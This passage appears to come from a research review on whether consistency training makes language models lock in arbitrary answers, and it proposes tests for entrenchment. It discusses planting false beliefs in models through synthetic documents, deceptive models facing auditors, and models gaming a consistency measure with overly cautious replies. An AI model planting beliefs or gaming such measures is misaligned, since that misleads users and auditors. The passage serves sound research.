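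Their other findings suggest that the resistance is partly a habit tied to the hint's position. In training, the hint always came before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt instead, activation matching removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints, on both models. If the models had only become surer of their answers, moving the hint should have mattered much less. Resistance depended least on the hint's position in Llama trained with rate matching.

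### No direct measurement yet

Neither Africa and Mani nor Gupta and colleagues measured whether arbitrary factual answers become fixed. No published study seems to have applied consistency training to questions like U and tracked the answer distribution for each question.

The closest evidence is indirect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines factual errors that models make with at least 95% confidence. In instruction-tuned models, over 68% of one group of these errors persisted across ten new samples. Agreement between samples barely distinguished such errors from correct answers, scoring 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. These results are consistent with post-training entrenching errors, but persistent errors could also come from false statements in the original training data.

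Chua and colleagues' paraphrase test suggests otherwise, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's neutral answers were no steadier after the three-step recipe than before. But they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer. If training had raised the probability of "yes" from 55% to 95% on a question like U, the test could have missed it, because "yes" would have been the most likely answer both times.

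### Are consistent models easier to audit?

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that greater consistency benefits safety, because a model that behaves consistently and describes its own behaviour accurately is easier to oversee. An auditor could learn from a few answers how the model will behave elsewhere, and a deceptive model would have to keep its false answers consistent across many related questions.

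They also warn about what they call degenerate fixed points, solutions that satisfy the consistency measure without being useful. For example, a model might avoid contradicting itself by giving only very cautious replies. To prevent this, they suggest combining consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. Rewarding specific answers might make entrenchment worse, because "yes" is more specific than "I'm not sure", while limiting the model's movement would slow it. They accept that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty, and that too much consistency could make a model rigid.

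Later experiments support the part of their argument about self-description. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to describe when it would refuse a request, and was rewarded when its descriptions matched its behaviour. Another model's success rate at predicting refusals from these descriptions rose from 36% to 92%.

The same paper has an experiment closer to U. The researchers trained a model to produce coin flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 10% and 90%. For half the coins, they also taught the model to state that probability. They then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips on 40 of the other coins. On the last ten, which were held out of this training, the fit between its stated probabilities and its flips reached an R² of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the model directly on the true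 probabilities for the 40 coins instead gave 0.62.

A model can therefore learn to report an uneven distribution without first making it one-sided. For auditors, "I'd say yes about 55% of the time" is more informative than a "yes" that never changes. Entrenchment would also remove an easy way for auditors to see that the model is unsure. Three neutral answers to U currently conflict about 74% of the time, but they would never conflict once the answer was fixed.

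### When is settling a question harmless?

Training a model to settle on one answer is harmless when the competing answers are equally good, as when it sometimes gives Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and sometimes as "New York City". The same goes for choices of spelling, units or layout.

Training a model to answer consistently can also be harmless, and even useful, when the model has a fixed belief that it sometimes misreports. If its answers vary because it is only partly confident, training can safely teach it to state that degree of confidence consistently, but not to give a flat "yes" or "no".

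On U, a flat answer changes how errors are spread across users, but not how often users get a wrong answer on average. Suppose the correct answer is "yes". The untrained model gives 45% of users the wrong answer. If training fixes the answer according to one random draw, there is a 55% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 45% chance that everybody does. Users who compare answers or ask twice can no longer discover the problem. This may not matter much for trivia, but it could for a drug interaction.

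Entrenchment also makes evidence less effective, at least if the model treats its new confidence as real. Suppose it reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the answer is "no" as if it is "yes". A rational reader who was 55% sure of "yes" should drop to 29%, while one who was 99% sure should drop only to 97%.

### Testing for entrenchment

Researchers need to find out whether training made the answer stable, and then how much the model relies on it. The table lists tests for both.

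| Test | Result that suggests entrenchment or mere habit |
|---|---|
| Neutral answers before and after | Many evenly split questions become one-sided |
| Two runs with separately drawn labels | Each model settles on its own labels |
| Unseen wordings | The answer is steady only in the trained wording |
| Control trained without hints | The control settles the same questions |
| Good evidence | The model moves less than it did before training |
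| Depth-of-belief tests | The answer doesn't affect related tasks |

The before-and-after comparison needs about 100 neutral answers per question, because five can't reliably distinguish U from S. S gives at least one "no" in five answers 23% of the time, so some questions will look unsettled at first and steadier later, even without training. Researchers can avoid mistaking this change for an effect of training by using one set of answers to select unsettled questions and a fresh set as the baseline.

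Training two copies of the model, each on its own set of labels drawn once per question, would provide stronger evidence. On questions like U, the two labels would differ about half the time. If the copies then consistently give opposite answers, the labels must have caused those answers. If both copies settle on the original modal answer, training has instead made the model's most common answer more frequent.

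Testing the model on unseen wordings shows how widely the new answer applies. A model that answers "yes" only to the trained wording has probably learned a response to that wording. For W, researchers should also check whether training on the first wording changes the answer to the second.

The control model should be trained without hints on the same neutral questions and labels, as in Chua and colleagues' experiment. If the control settles U as much as the model trained with hints does, the cause is training on self-generated answers. If only the model trained with hints settles U, learning to resist pressure has contributed.

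To test how the model responds to evidence, researchers can show it a reliable document that contradicts its answer, a hint that contradicts the answer without giving evidence, and an irrelevant text of similar length. They should use documents supporting each answer and compare the results with those of the original model. A well-trained model would ignore the hint but change its answer after reading the document. If it ignored both, that would suggest the answer had become entrenched.

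The most thorough tests of how deeply a model holds a belief come from research on planting false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses a planted fact in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as facts it already knew. One planted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

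Researchers planted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the facts in related tasks, but it often gave them up when challenged. Facts planted by editing the weights directly mostly failed to carry over to related tasks. Training on 40,000 varied documents written as if the fact were true produced beliefs that usually passed all three kinds of test, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

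Challenging a model over several turns seems especially good at exposing shallow beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever facts appear in a special part of the prompt. These models adopted the facts better than an ordinary model did, but they gave in to repeated pushback more than models trained on documents about a single fact.

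Training can therefore create a deep false belief, but the successful method used far more material than one label per question. Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents mattered a great deal, and that training on paraphrases alone generalized less well. A model trained to answer "yes" to a question about a treaty date might repeat that answer in every quiz but still use a different date when writing a timeline. However, their hardest cases were claims the model had strong reasons to reject, and it has no such reason to reject either answer to U.
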